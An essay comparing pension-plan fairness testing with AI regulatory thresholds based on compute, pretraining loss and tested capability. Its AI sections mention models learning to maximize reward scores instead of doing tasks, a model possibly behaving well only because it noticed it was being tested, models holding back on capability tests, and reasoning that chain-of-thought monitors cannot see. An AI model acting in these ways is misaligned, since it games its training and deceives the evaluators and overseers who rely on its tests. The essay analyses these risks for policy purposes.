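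Zelinsky's later work supports Orszag and Stein on the facts. In *The Defined Contribution Paradigm*, Zelinsky (2004) describes new comparability plans as individual account plans that "mimic defined benefit pensions". He explains that the people who choose a firm's plan are generally its older and better-paid employees, and that new comparability plans give these employees the funding pattern of a defined benefit plan without its funding rules or insurance premiums. Those rules and premiums help to ensure that workers get the pensions their employer promised, so part of the employer's saving comes from not paying for that protection.

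The second part of Orszag and Stein's reply concerns legal limits. In 2001 an employer could put up to $35,000 a year into an employee's defined contribution account, while a separate limit applied to pensions from defined benefit plans. For employees under about 45, the pension limit was worth less than the contribution limit. Orszag and Stein give the example of a 35-year-old owner with a 20-year-old employee, where a cross-tested plan could provide the owner with $35,000 a year but a defined benefit plan could probably provide less than $20,000. Since 2000 employers had also been able to use both limits in full, so they could run a defined benefit plan alongside a cross-tested plan and favour older staff in both.

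This shows that the two plans are not legally interchangeable, but it does not help much with the typical case. The owners in the eight-person firm are 50 and 55, old enough that the pension limit is the more generous one, so Zelinsky could reply that a defined benefit plan would let them shelter even more.

The argument from risk also has a weakness, which Orszag and Stein acknowledge. In a small firm, an owner who takes on the plan's investment risk as employer still bears it personally, because the firm's money is the owner's money. Young workers tend to leave with a small lump sum long before a guaranteed pension would mean much to them. The federal insurance also does not cover every small plan, as Zelinsky notes of smaller professional firms. An industry survey cited by Orszag and Stein found that 90% of new comparability plans belonged to businesses with fifty or fewer employees, so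 the firms that use cross-testing most are also those where the two kinds of plan are most alike.

Orszag and Stein conclude that where the two plans are roughly equivalent, both should lose the tax relief. Zelinsky would allow both. Equivalence cannot decide between these positions, because it requires only that the law treat the two plans alike. The answer depends on what the subsidy is for. If it exists to provide retirement income for ordinary workers, a plan that gives a total of $4,950 to six of them and $60,000 to two owners is hard to defend, and relabelling it as a defined benefit plan would not make it better. Zelinsky avoids this conclusion because he does not accept that the tax treatment of pensions is a subsidy.

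Some supporters of cross-testing also argue that owners often cannot afford to save while building a business and need to catch up in middle age. That is a fair reason to allow larger contributions late in life. But Orszag and Stein point out that a 50-year-old doctor who already has several million dollars in retirement plans can use cross-testing too, while an older employee with no savings gets no similar help from a new comparability plan. The 60-year-old in their example has five years left to save and receives $1,200.

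The Treasury's final rules of June 2001 still let employers choose to test defined contribution plans on projected pensions. PLANSPONSOR's *Final Comparability Regs Published* (2001) reported that many plans now first had to pay rank-and-file employees a minimum contribution, called the gateway. Fifteen years later, PLANADVISER's *Cross-Testing Plans Can Benefit Older, Highly Paid Employees* quoted a financial adviser on how a company could add cross-testing to an ordinary 401(k) plan.

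## Choosing the measure for an AI threshold: compute, pretraining loss or tested capability

The eight-person firm's plan failed when the test measured contributions and passed when it measured projected pensions, although the money was the same. An AI model can also fall on either side of a threshold, depending on whether the rule measures the operations used to train it, how well it predicts text, or what it can do in tests. But while employers wanted small contributions to look generous, a developer close to a threshold wants a capable model to look weak.

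### Compute

Compute appeals to lawmakers because it is available before training starts and is hard to disguise. An outsider can estimate the total from the number of chips and how long they ran. Aside from disputing which operations count, a developer can lower the total only by accepting a weaker model or training more efficiently.

Developers want to train more efficiently whether or not a threshold exists. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that training algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and under 3 × 10²⁴ in two. A fixed compute threshold therefore lets through increasingly capable models each year, even if nobody tries to avoid it.

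In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that pushed the frontier of capability. The count includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the largest models may have used more, since Kaplan's statement covers only "most" of them.

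This does not show that Anthropic designed its models to stay below the line in the California, New York and Illinois laws. Using less compute for training saves money regardless of the law. In the ten-person firm, by contrast, giving two clerks 20% of pay made little sense except as a way to pass the test. Anthropic has also been asking legislators since June 2026 to lower the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵, which would be an odd request from a company trying to stay below the higher one. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said a 10²⁶ line can miss capable models and had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside the rules. He expected the lower line to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes it trains more efficiently than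 its rivals, though he acknowledged that he cannot see their data.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had objected a few days earlier that a 10²⁵ cutoff could raise costs for smaller developers and help their richer competitors. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he put the leading models at roughly 10²⁷ operations. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models turned out to have used less than a tenth of that. Applying the lower threshold only to large developers would address part of his objection. But if efficiency improves sixfold a year, a tenfold cut in the threshold would offset only about fifteen months of progress.

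Kaplan goes further and suggests that a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ operations in any single run. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need so much of it to run experiments and generate training data. A cap on a company's total compute would therefore restrain the company in a way that a threshold for each model does not, but existing laws only set thresholds for each model.

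### Pachocki's proposal for common limits

Developers train a large language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or a piece of a word, across an enormous amount of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as coding and science problems, and the developer adjusts it towards the kinds of answers that score well. Pretraining loss measures the result of the first stage only:

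loss = average of −ln(*p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gives the right token a 40% chance every time, its loss is 0.92. At 50% the loss is 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Researchers often report the loss as perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (November 22, 2026), argued that developers should use pretraining loss to compare their models and to set shared safety standards. Developers normally keep these losses secret, but he published them for OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 onwards. On a fixed set of text from OpenAI's codebase, GPT-6.2 Astra had a loss of 0.761 and an unreleased model had a loss of 0.732.

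Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and to commit to not crossing each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would need to reach a concrete milestone before going further, such as a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He expects further transformative capabilities to appear at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

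That uncertainty is part of Pachocki's case for using loss. A capability test can find only the abilities that somebody thought to test for, while a falling loss may be a sign of others. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the debate, Pachocki also values loss because it summarizes a wide range of abilities in one number, does not reach a ceiling as ordinary benchmarks do, and is available before the riskier reinforcement learning stage.

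The limit could matter very soon. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. At the faster rate, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.732 to the top of Pachocki's range in about two and a half months and to the bottom in about four months.

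### Which models would a loss limit stop?

Kaplan replied on December 4 with Anthropic's own loss figures. He agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it, partly because it leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. His best evidence comes from four older OpenAI models. The capability scores, which 机器之心 reports along with the losses, come from an internal Anthropic index that combines the results of many tests.

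| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models with publicly available settings and its own with the best internal ones, so scores from the two companies are not strictly comparable. This does not affect the table, because all four models are OpenAI's.

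Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern, with scores of 130, 132.9 and 140.5 at the same loss of 0.279. Much newer models show it too. An internal Anthropic model from August 2026 had a lower loss than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but also a lower score (175.8 against 177.4). A rule against models with a loss below 0.24 would have stopped the August model and allowed the higher-scoring Opus 5.5.

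Over longer periods, capability does rise as loss falls. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, the loss fell from 0.279 to 0.237 and the score rose from 130 to 179.4. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's view that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability and no upper bound. A low loss is therefore a good reason to start worrying about a model. But a limit has to show that the models it permits are weak enough, and a high loss doesn't show that.

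The two measures have also improved at different rates. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Yet Epoch AI found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its composite index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. A loss limit would have registered very little of that progress.

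In 2026 the mismatch reversed. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that METR estimates a four- to tenfold acceleration in OpenAI's loss, but that capability scores have not accelerated to match. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the loss curve is an artefact of measurement, according to Mowshowitz, who doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test text is a small sample. If the acceleration is real, a given fall in loss now brings a smaller gain in measured capability than it used to. Either way, nobody has a reliable formula for converting loss into a capability score, which a legislator would need to set a loss threshold.

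### Making the loss look worse

Kaplan's next objection is that a developer can easily raise a model's reported loss. Developers usually make smaller adjustments to the model towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. A developer could change how it does this so that the loss stays higher. It could also train partly towards a goal other than predicting the next token, or measure the loss on text in a slightly different format from the training data. None of these steps need make the final model worse after reinforcement learning, and customers neither see the loss nor pay for it.

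The same commercial logic explains why the loss figures published so far are fairly believable. OpenAI had been trying to lower its loss, and a low loss on text the model has not seen is hard to fake. Once loss is used as a limit, the developer wants it to be high, and it is easy to make a model predict text badly. Doing so while keeping the model's other abilities is harder, though Kaplan thinks it is still easy enough.

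In the comments on Manheim's post, the AI policy researcher Zach Stein-Perlman agreed that a developer could surely raise the loss with only trivial damage to the capabilities it cares about. Manheim answered that loss is harder to game than most plausible measures. But he conceded that deliberate sabotage, which is the main concern for a legal limit, would be easy on a particular set of text.

A model with a worse loss can give better answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that perplexity does not always favour the more accurate model, because it also depends on how confident the model is. Suppose two models answer questions that each have two possible answers. One is right 90% of the time and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 99.9%. The other is right 80% of the time and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 80%. The first has a loss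 of 0.69 and the second 0.50, because confident mistakes add heavily to the loss. A developer could therefore raise a model's loss by making it overconfident, without changing which answer it prefers. An auditor could correct for this, but only if they knew to look for it.

### Whose tokens?

Even honest developers would have trouble comparing their loss figures, because loss is usually averaged per token and companies use different tokenizers, the software that divides text into tokens. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers its loss per token. A common threshold that didn't adjust for this would make Anthropic's models look closer to it than they are.

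For example, suppose two models predict a word equally well, each with a total loss of 1.2 on that word. The loss per token is 1.2 if the tokenizer treats the word as one token, but 0.6 if it splits the word in two. A developer that wanted to stay above a limit could switch to longer tokens, which would raise its loss per token without changing how well the model predicts.

Several OpenAI employees replied that they had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was not difficult. They have a point, since a rule could remove this problem by using loss per character, but the text would still differ between developers. OpenAI measures loss on its own code and Anthropic on its own data, so Anthropic's figures of 0.2 to 0.3 are not comparable with OpenAI's 0.7 to 0.9. A common limit would need a common set of text that no developer had trained on, and somebody would have to keep it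 secret.

The IRS's common unit for contributions and pensions caused trouble once employers used it for plans that didn't need it. Adjusting for differences between tokenizers is much simpler than forecasting investment returns, but companies would still have reason to lobby over the formula.

### More reinforcement learning

Kaplan expects that if a rule limited only pretraining, developers would start from smaller, cheaper pretrained models and train them much harder with reinforcement learning. They might even move some next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, where the limit would not apply. He thinks the resulting models could be more dangerous than the ones the limit was meant to prevent.

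He is concerned about what reinforcement learning rewards. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments that each set tasks and score the results. If an environment's scoring is careless, intensive training can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing the task. 机器之心 reports that flawed environments contributed to recent alignment incidents, in which models acted against their developers' intentions.

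Kaplan also reports results in which models with stronger pretraining behaved better. Anthropic put four models through the same later training and then ran automated audits for misaligned behaviour. On a scale where lower is better, Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67.

This is thin evidence for a large claim. It comes from four models at one company, and Kaplan himself calls it preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, so it may have behaved well only for the audit. The comparison varies the strength of the pretrained model while the later training stays the same. None of the four is the kind of model Kaplan fears, a small one with far more reinforcement learning.

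Pachocki makes a safety argument for limiting pretraining. OpenAI found that as models' loss falls, they can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. If hidden reasoning is the main danger, a limit on pretraining addresses it fairly directly. Kaplan accepts the finding and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked to. But he expects the AI systems that monitor these models to improve along with pretraining, so on balance he thinks unrestrained reinforcement learning is the bigger risk. They disagree about which stage of training produces the more dangerous behaviour, and neither company has the data to settle the question yet.

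### Testing what the model can do

A test of the finished model includes the gains from both stages, however the developer achieved them. The simplest kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a score. Models soon score close to the maximum on any one benchmark. The newsletter Understanding AI reports how scores rose on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing scores 25%. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so an honest score cannot go much above 93%, and a threshold of 95% would never stop any model.

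A composite index gets around this by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI bases on the work of Ho and colleagues. It uses item response theory, a statistical method that also lets exam boards compare students who took different papers. In a common form of the method, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

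expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*s* × (*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *s* is how sharply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The statistician finds the values of *C*, *D* and *s* that best fit all the available results.

Suppose two models have capabilities of 3 and 5, and *s* is 1. On a benchmark of difficulty 0, they should score 95% and 99%, which hardly distinguishes them. On a benchmark of difficulty 3, they should score 50% and 88%. The index can use the harder benchmark to separate these two models and the easier one to place weaker models on the same scale. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, explains that not every model has to be tested on every benchmark. New benchmarks can therefore replace those that are no longer useful without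 restarting the scale.

Kaplan argues that an index of this kind is also hard to push down. A developer that wants a low score after training has to make its product worse and lose customers, or lie about the results and risk an auditor finding out. This is the strongest argument for tested capability, but it is a little too optimistic, because a developer could also test the model with less time or weaker tools than its customers will have. The choice of benchmarks also affects the score. Anthropic's version of the index uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and *Epoch AI*, from the same set of notes, warns that the index's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones. If a legal threshold were set at 180, a company that chose its own benchmarks could have a lot of influence over whether its model scored above or below it.

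A general index also hides differences between abilities. A model could have a modest overall score and still be unusually good at helping someone make a pathogen. Developers use targeted tests for dangers like this. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one that measures how much a model improves novices' success at simulating the main steps of a biological attack. Such a test comes much closer to measuring what the three state laws mean by catastrophic risk, but it is slow, needs human subjects, and can only be designed for a danger someone has already thought of.

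Tested capability is the last of the three measures to become available. A developer can estimate compute before training and measure loss halfway through, but it can test the finished model only after training, when it may already be using it. Anthropic's lowest-loss model, an internal one, scored 186.3 in November, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2. The company was using that model internally when Kaplan published the figures.

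### Inputs and projections

Compute is the closest equivalent of contributions in a pension plan. Both are inputs that can be added up today without a forecast, and neither shows what the input will eventually produce. However, a compute threshold can go out of date because it compares this year's model with a number chosen years ago. The pension test avoids this problem by comparing two groups' contributions in the same year, so it stays current when investment returns change.

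A legislature could try to fix this by multiplying each model's compute by an estimate of how much algorithms had improved. This would work like cross-testing, with an assumed rate of progress in place of the assumed rate of return. With an assumed sixfold improvement in efficiency each year, a run of 10²⁵ operations two years after the base date would count as 3.6 × 10²⁶, above a threshold of 10²⁶, but with a threefold improvement it would count as 9 × 10²⁵ and fall below it. A single rate would also favour any developer that is more efficient than average, as Anthropic believes it is.

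Using pretraining loss to predict a model's capability is like using an employer's contributions to predict a pension. The developer measures the loss and the employer pays the contributions, but predicting the outcome from either requires an assumption. Pension projections assumed growth of 8.5% a year for up to four decades. A rule based on loss would have to assume how much capability the developer will add in the second stage, and the three OpenAI models with a loss of about 0.90 ended up scoring from 127 to 149.

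Capability tests have no close counterpart in cross-testing. The nearest would be to wait until the clerks retired and check what pensions they got. That would have shown far better whether the subsidy reached ordinary workers, but it would have come forty years too late to change the plan. AI developers can test a model's capabilities in weeks or months.

### Using several measures at once

Both sides of the loss debate want more than one measure. Pachocki's proposal mentions "other measurements". Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a general capability index, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. How much the extra measures help depends on how the rule combines the results.

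The four OpenAI models show why. With two invented limits, a loss below 0.89 and a capability score above 140, a rule could stop any model that crosses either limit, or only models that cross both.

| Model | Loss below 0.89 | Score above 140 | Stopped if it crosses either | Stopped only if it crosses both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | No | No | No |
| o1 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| o3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
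| GPT-4.5 | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The "either" rule stops three of the four models. The "both" rule stops none, so it is weaker than each limit on its own, even though it uses two tests. Pension law ended up close to the "both" rule, because employers could choose their measure and a plan failed only if it failed on both. The second measure would have restrained employers if their plans had needed to pass on both.

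An "either" rule also makes the tricks with loss much less useful. A developer that inflates its loss still has to get past the capability index, and one that switches to heavy reinforcement learning will raise its score on that index. However, the rule will also stop more harmless models, possibly including GPT-4.5, whose low loss did not come with an especially high score. A sensible response would be to use low loss to trigger closer testing and the capability results to decide whether to stop a model. This is roughly the role Kaplan has in mind for loss.

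Compute and pretraining loss are poor guides to what a model can do, but they are worth keeping beside capability tests because they are likely to go wrong for different reasons. Compute does not depend on how the model behaves in a test, and developers measure pretraining loss before the stage of training in which a model has the most opportunity to learn what examiners reward. Adding more capability tests would help less, because they all depend on the model showing its full ability during testing. If the model recognises the test and holds back, or the developer makes only a half-hearted attempt to draw out its abilities, the results of a general index, a biological threat simulation and a test of evading monitors can all be too low together.

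## Deciding who and what is counted

Even a well-chosen measure can mislead if an employer or developer controls what goes into it. Retirement plan tests use percentages of pay and usually give each employee equal weight, so the cheapest person for an employer to add is someone who earned almost nothing that year.

### The $500 employee

Suppose a firm has 20 rank-and-file employees who save an average of 3% of pay in its 401(k) plan. The highly compensated group may save up to an average of 5%. The rules also let the employer count some of its own contributions as employee savings. One of the 20 worked for a week in August, earned $500 and saved nothing. If the employer puts $500 into that person's account, the person's savings rate rises from zero to 100%. This raises the average for the 20 employees by five points, to 8%, and the limit for the highly compensated group rises to 10%. If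 the only member of that group earns $200,000, that person can now save up to $20,000 instead of $10,000.

The other 19 employees get nothing. If they earn $40,000 each, the firm would have to spend $38,025 to raise the average by the same five points while giving everyone an equal percentage.

The Treasury dealt with this in 401(k) regulations that it finished in December 2004 and applied from 2006. The test now excludes any part of such a contribution above 5% of the employee's pay or twice the rate that at least half of the rank and file receive, whichever is higher. Only $25 of the $500 would count, and the average would rise by a quarter of a point. An employer can still favour its lowest-paid staff a little, but lifting this firm's average by five points would cost more than $30,000.

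Low-paid temporary staff can also help a plan pass the tests on employer contributions. In the ten-person firm described earlier, the plan passed because two clerks received 20% of pay, like the owner. The owner could instead hire two students for a few days, pay them $500 each and let them join the plan immediately. If the students get 25% of pay and the clerks drop to 6%, the plan still passes. The owner's rate group now includes two of ten rank-and-file employees and one of two highly compensated ones, so its ratio is 40%, above the threshold of about 28%. The average contribution rate for rank-and-file employees is 75% of the average for highly compensated ones. The students' contributions cost the firm $250, and it saves $8,400 on the clerks'. The students may also leave before they gain a permanent right to the money.

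On October 22, 2004, Carol Gold of the IRS issued a memorandum on plans that relied on low-paid, short-service workers to pass the fairness tests. It also worried some employers whose plans did not do this. In a BenefitsLink forum discussion begun by katieinny (2005), a consultant had shown the memorandum to a small company and warned that its plan might lose its tax relief. Most of the practitioners who replied thought the IRS objected to manipulative hiring and not to cross-testing in general. One thought that a plan covering only the owners and a mail room staffed entirely by 16-year-olds might pass the tests, but that IRS agents would still reject it. Another reported that IRS officials at a Los Angeles conference had said they were concerned only with abusive cases, and he later linked to an IRS letter that he took as confirmation.

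Another participant doubted that short-service staff could help the plans he usually saw very much, because those plans required a year's service, 1,000 hours of work and employment on the last day of the year. These requirements are a sensible protection, but the employer decides whether to include them.

### Splitting the employer

An employer can also change the result by redefining the groups. Milliman's *A retirement plan sponsor’s guide to nondiscrimination testing* (2026) describes an option that limits the highly compensated group to the best-paid 20%. Suppose 40 of a law firm's 100 employees earn more than the $160,000 limit and none of them is an owner. The option moves 20 of the 40 into the rank and file. Generous contributions for the well-paid lawyers among them then raise that group's average, which makes it easier for the firm to give its secretaries less and still pass.

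The law tests related companies as a single employer. Otherwise, a doctor could set up one company that employed only the doctor and another that employed the nurses and receptionists, and the first company's plan would pass easily because it covered that company's whole workforce. As Milliman explains, companies are generally related if one owns at least 80% of the other, or if a common parent owns at least 80% of each.

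Planners soon found ways to keep ownership below 80%. In *Garland v. Commissioner* (1979), the Tax Court considered a doctor's company that owned half of a medical partnership. Because this was less than 80%, the court allowed the company's plan to leave out the partnership's staff. Congress responded in 1980 with an additional rule for service businesses that work together, which can apply at much lower levels of ownership. The rule made the law more complicated, because a firm now has to examine its working relationships as well as its ownership.

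### Which operations count

Just as an employer might try to leave some workers out of a retirement plan test, an AI developer may be able to leave out some of the computation that went into a model. President Biden's executive order did not make clear whether fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, counted towards its compute threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, pointed out that a developer could stop training just below the threshold and call the rest fine-tuning. They estimated that fine-tuning improves a language model's performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, once it reaches 14.4% of the original training compute, and they proposed counting it when it exceeds 15%. California's SB 53 is stricter because it counts all the fine-tuning that a developer applies to its model.

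Deciding whether to count computation that took place in a different model is harder. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student is a new model, not a modified one, so the teacher's training seems to fall outside SB 53's total. The law also does not mention synthetic data, which is training material that another model produced, but Recital 111 of the EU AI Act counts generating such data along with pretraining and fine-tuning.

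An invented model shows how much this can matter.

| Work that went into the model | Operations | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁵ |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 3 × 10²⁵ | 9 × 10²⁵ |
| Generating synthetic data | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Training the teacher | 10²⁶ | 2.1 × 10²⁶ |

This model is below California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations if the developer counts only pretraining and fine-tuning, but above it if the developer also counts the compute used to generate synthetic data. Pretraining alone exceeds the EU's lower threshold.

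In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend that developers count all computation that directly contributes to updating the deployed model's parameters, unless a clear criterion excludes it. They note that the boundaries between stages are blurring. In self-play, for example, a model learns from its own attempts, so much of the computation goes into running the model rather than adjusting it.

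Including everything would also produce some absurd results, because adding the teacher's 10²⁶ operations to every student's total would make a tiny model that runs on a phone a frontier model. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest assuming instead that reusing a model can reduce the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. A student trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations could then count as 1.5 × 10²⁶. This avoids tracing every teacher, but like cross-testing, it depends on an assumed conversion rate. They acknowledge that the experiments behind such estimates were not designed to measure the savings.

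Developers can also save an estimated 20% to 76% of the training compute by enlarging a trained model and continuing its training. Or they can train a model with about a hundredth of the compute and usually make up for it by spending 100 to 1,000 times the efficient amount of computation on each answer. Few customers would pay for that much computation to get ordinary answers, but someone might pay for it to get the answer to a single dangerous question. Neither Biden's order nor the EU Act counts the computation used to answer questions.

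Responsibility becomes unclear when one company modifies another's model. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the second company becomes the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Two companies could modify a model in turn, each using 30% of that compute, and neither would exceed the threshold unless the regulator added their compute together. The same problem arose in *Garland* with an 80% threshold.

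The revenue test in SB 53 handles ownership better. Because it includes affiliates, a company cannot avoid the heavier duties by moving its profitable products into a sister company. The act defines affiliates by control and gives no ownership percentage, so planners have no 80% threshold to stay below. Lawyers can still argue about whether a cloud company controls a small developer by owning a third of it and supplying all its chips. However, the test does not count money from investors, so the heavier duties do not apply to a developer that has raised billions of dollars but sells nothing.

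### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 regulates the software that employers use to choose job candidates, but leaves much of the counting to the employers. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes it as the first law of its kind in the nation. An employer that uses an automated hiring tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year and publish the results. The city has enforced the law since July 2023.

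The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the group that the tool selects most often

If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The calculation closely resembles the pension coverage ratio, but the city sets no minimum. Auditors and employers often compare the result with 0.8, a rule of thumb from the 1978 federal guidelines on hiring discrimination.

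Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports a Stanford study's finding that tools can pass such audits and still discriminate by race and role. This can happen, for example, when the auditor combines different jobs, as in these invented figures.

| Job | Men selected | Women selected | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 30 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 0.50 |
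| Clerk | 50 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.83 |
| Both jobs | 80 of 200 | 75 of 200 | 0.94 |

The tool is half as likely to select a woman as a man for an engineering job, but the combined ratio for both jobs looks excellent. An employer who wanted a good ratio would prefer to audit them together.

The employer also decides whether the law covers its tool. The city's rules apply only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If a score and an interview count equally, the employer can reasonably conclude that it needs no audit. Outsiders cannot easily check how much weight recruiters give the score.

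For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators search for the documents that 391 employers should have published if the law covered them. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The researchers could not say how many of the others had broken the law, because an employer without an audit may have decided that its tool was outside the rules. Nearly all the published audits showed ratios above 0.8. The tools may be that fair, but employers with worse results also have a good reason to decide that the law does not apply to them.

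An audit by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025 suggests that some employers were not complying. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, but the state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. The city department responsible has since become more aggressive in general, with a new commissioner and more staff and money, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). More inspectors would help, but they would still have to argue with each employer about how much a score mattered. A better rule would require every employer that uses such a tool to register it, and to publish its reasons if it claims an exemption, so that saying nothing would be a violation.

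### Models used only inside the company

Similarly, when a duty begins with public release, an AI developer can postpone the duty by keeping its best model for its own engineers, who may be using it to build the next one. The three state laws partly address this by requiring safety frameworks to cover extensive internal use, but they require public reports on a new model only when the developer releases it.

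Anthropic's internal models have been meaningfully ahead of its public ones. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* uses a chart from METR to show that the best internal model led by an average of about five points on the company's capability index from late February to late September 2026. In November, the gap was about seven points, according to Kaplan's figures.

Brinton proposes letting developers use only publicly released models for their own research. This would remove the advantage of holding a model back, but the rule would depend heavily on how "released" is defined, because a developer could offer a model to three friendly customers at a very high price and call it public.

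Another option is a deployment lag, which would require a developer to do its AI research with models at least, say, six months old. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) think a cap on research compute would work about as well or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. Either rule needs a way to tell internal from external use. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) warns that a company could have a publicly available model, its own or another company's, do AI research and then bring the results in-house. This work would look like ordinary customer use.

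### Sorting a company's compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) is the most detailed attempt at this kind of accounting. It proposes limiting the share of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable. A version posted under the same title (Larsen and Dean, 2026) roughly estimates that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (AI systems rapidly improving their successors) by a year. Dean and Larsen published quickly and say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

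Under the plan, a company logs every job on its chips, recording the user, chip type, duration and, where relevant, the model and data. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, then uses AI classifiers and human reviewers to separate capabilities work from everything else. It might publish the result every two weeks, and an outside auditor would then verify it. In the authors' example, the shares change as follows.

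| Use of compute | Without a limit | With compute moved away from capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities work | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Filters against misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first row includes customer use that feeds back into training, a sensible precaution against collecting training data under the heading of customer service.

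The cap depends on how work is classified, and Dean and Larsen admit that they cannot define capabilities work precisely. They include anything that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, offer a fuller definition and accept that it will sometimes misclassify work. They would much rather count harmless work as capabilities work than miss work that speeds up AI, since companies will rename projects to escape the cap. They note that the most robust definition would count everything a company does, but they want to leave room for safety research and for public access to models.

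That preference might lead a company to choose safety projects for how easily it can classify them rather than how much they reduce risk. For example, a project that stops a model from cheating on its tasks may also make it a better programmer, and would then have to compete for space under the cap with work that has no safety benefit. I expect this would be a real problem at 15%, though a smaller one than letting companies classify their own work generously.

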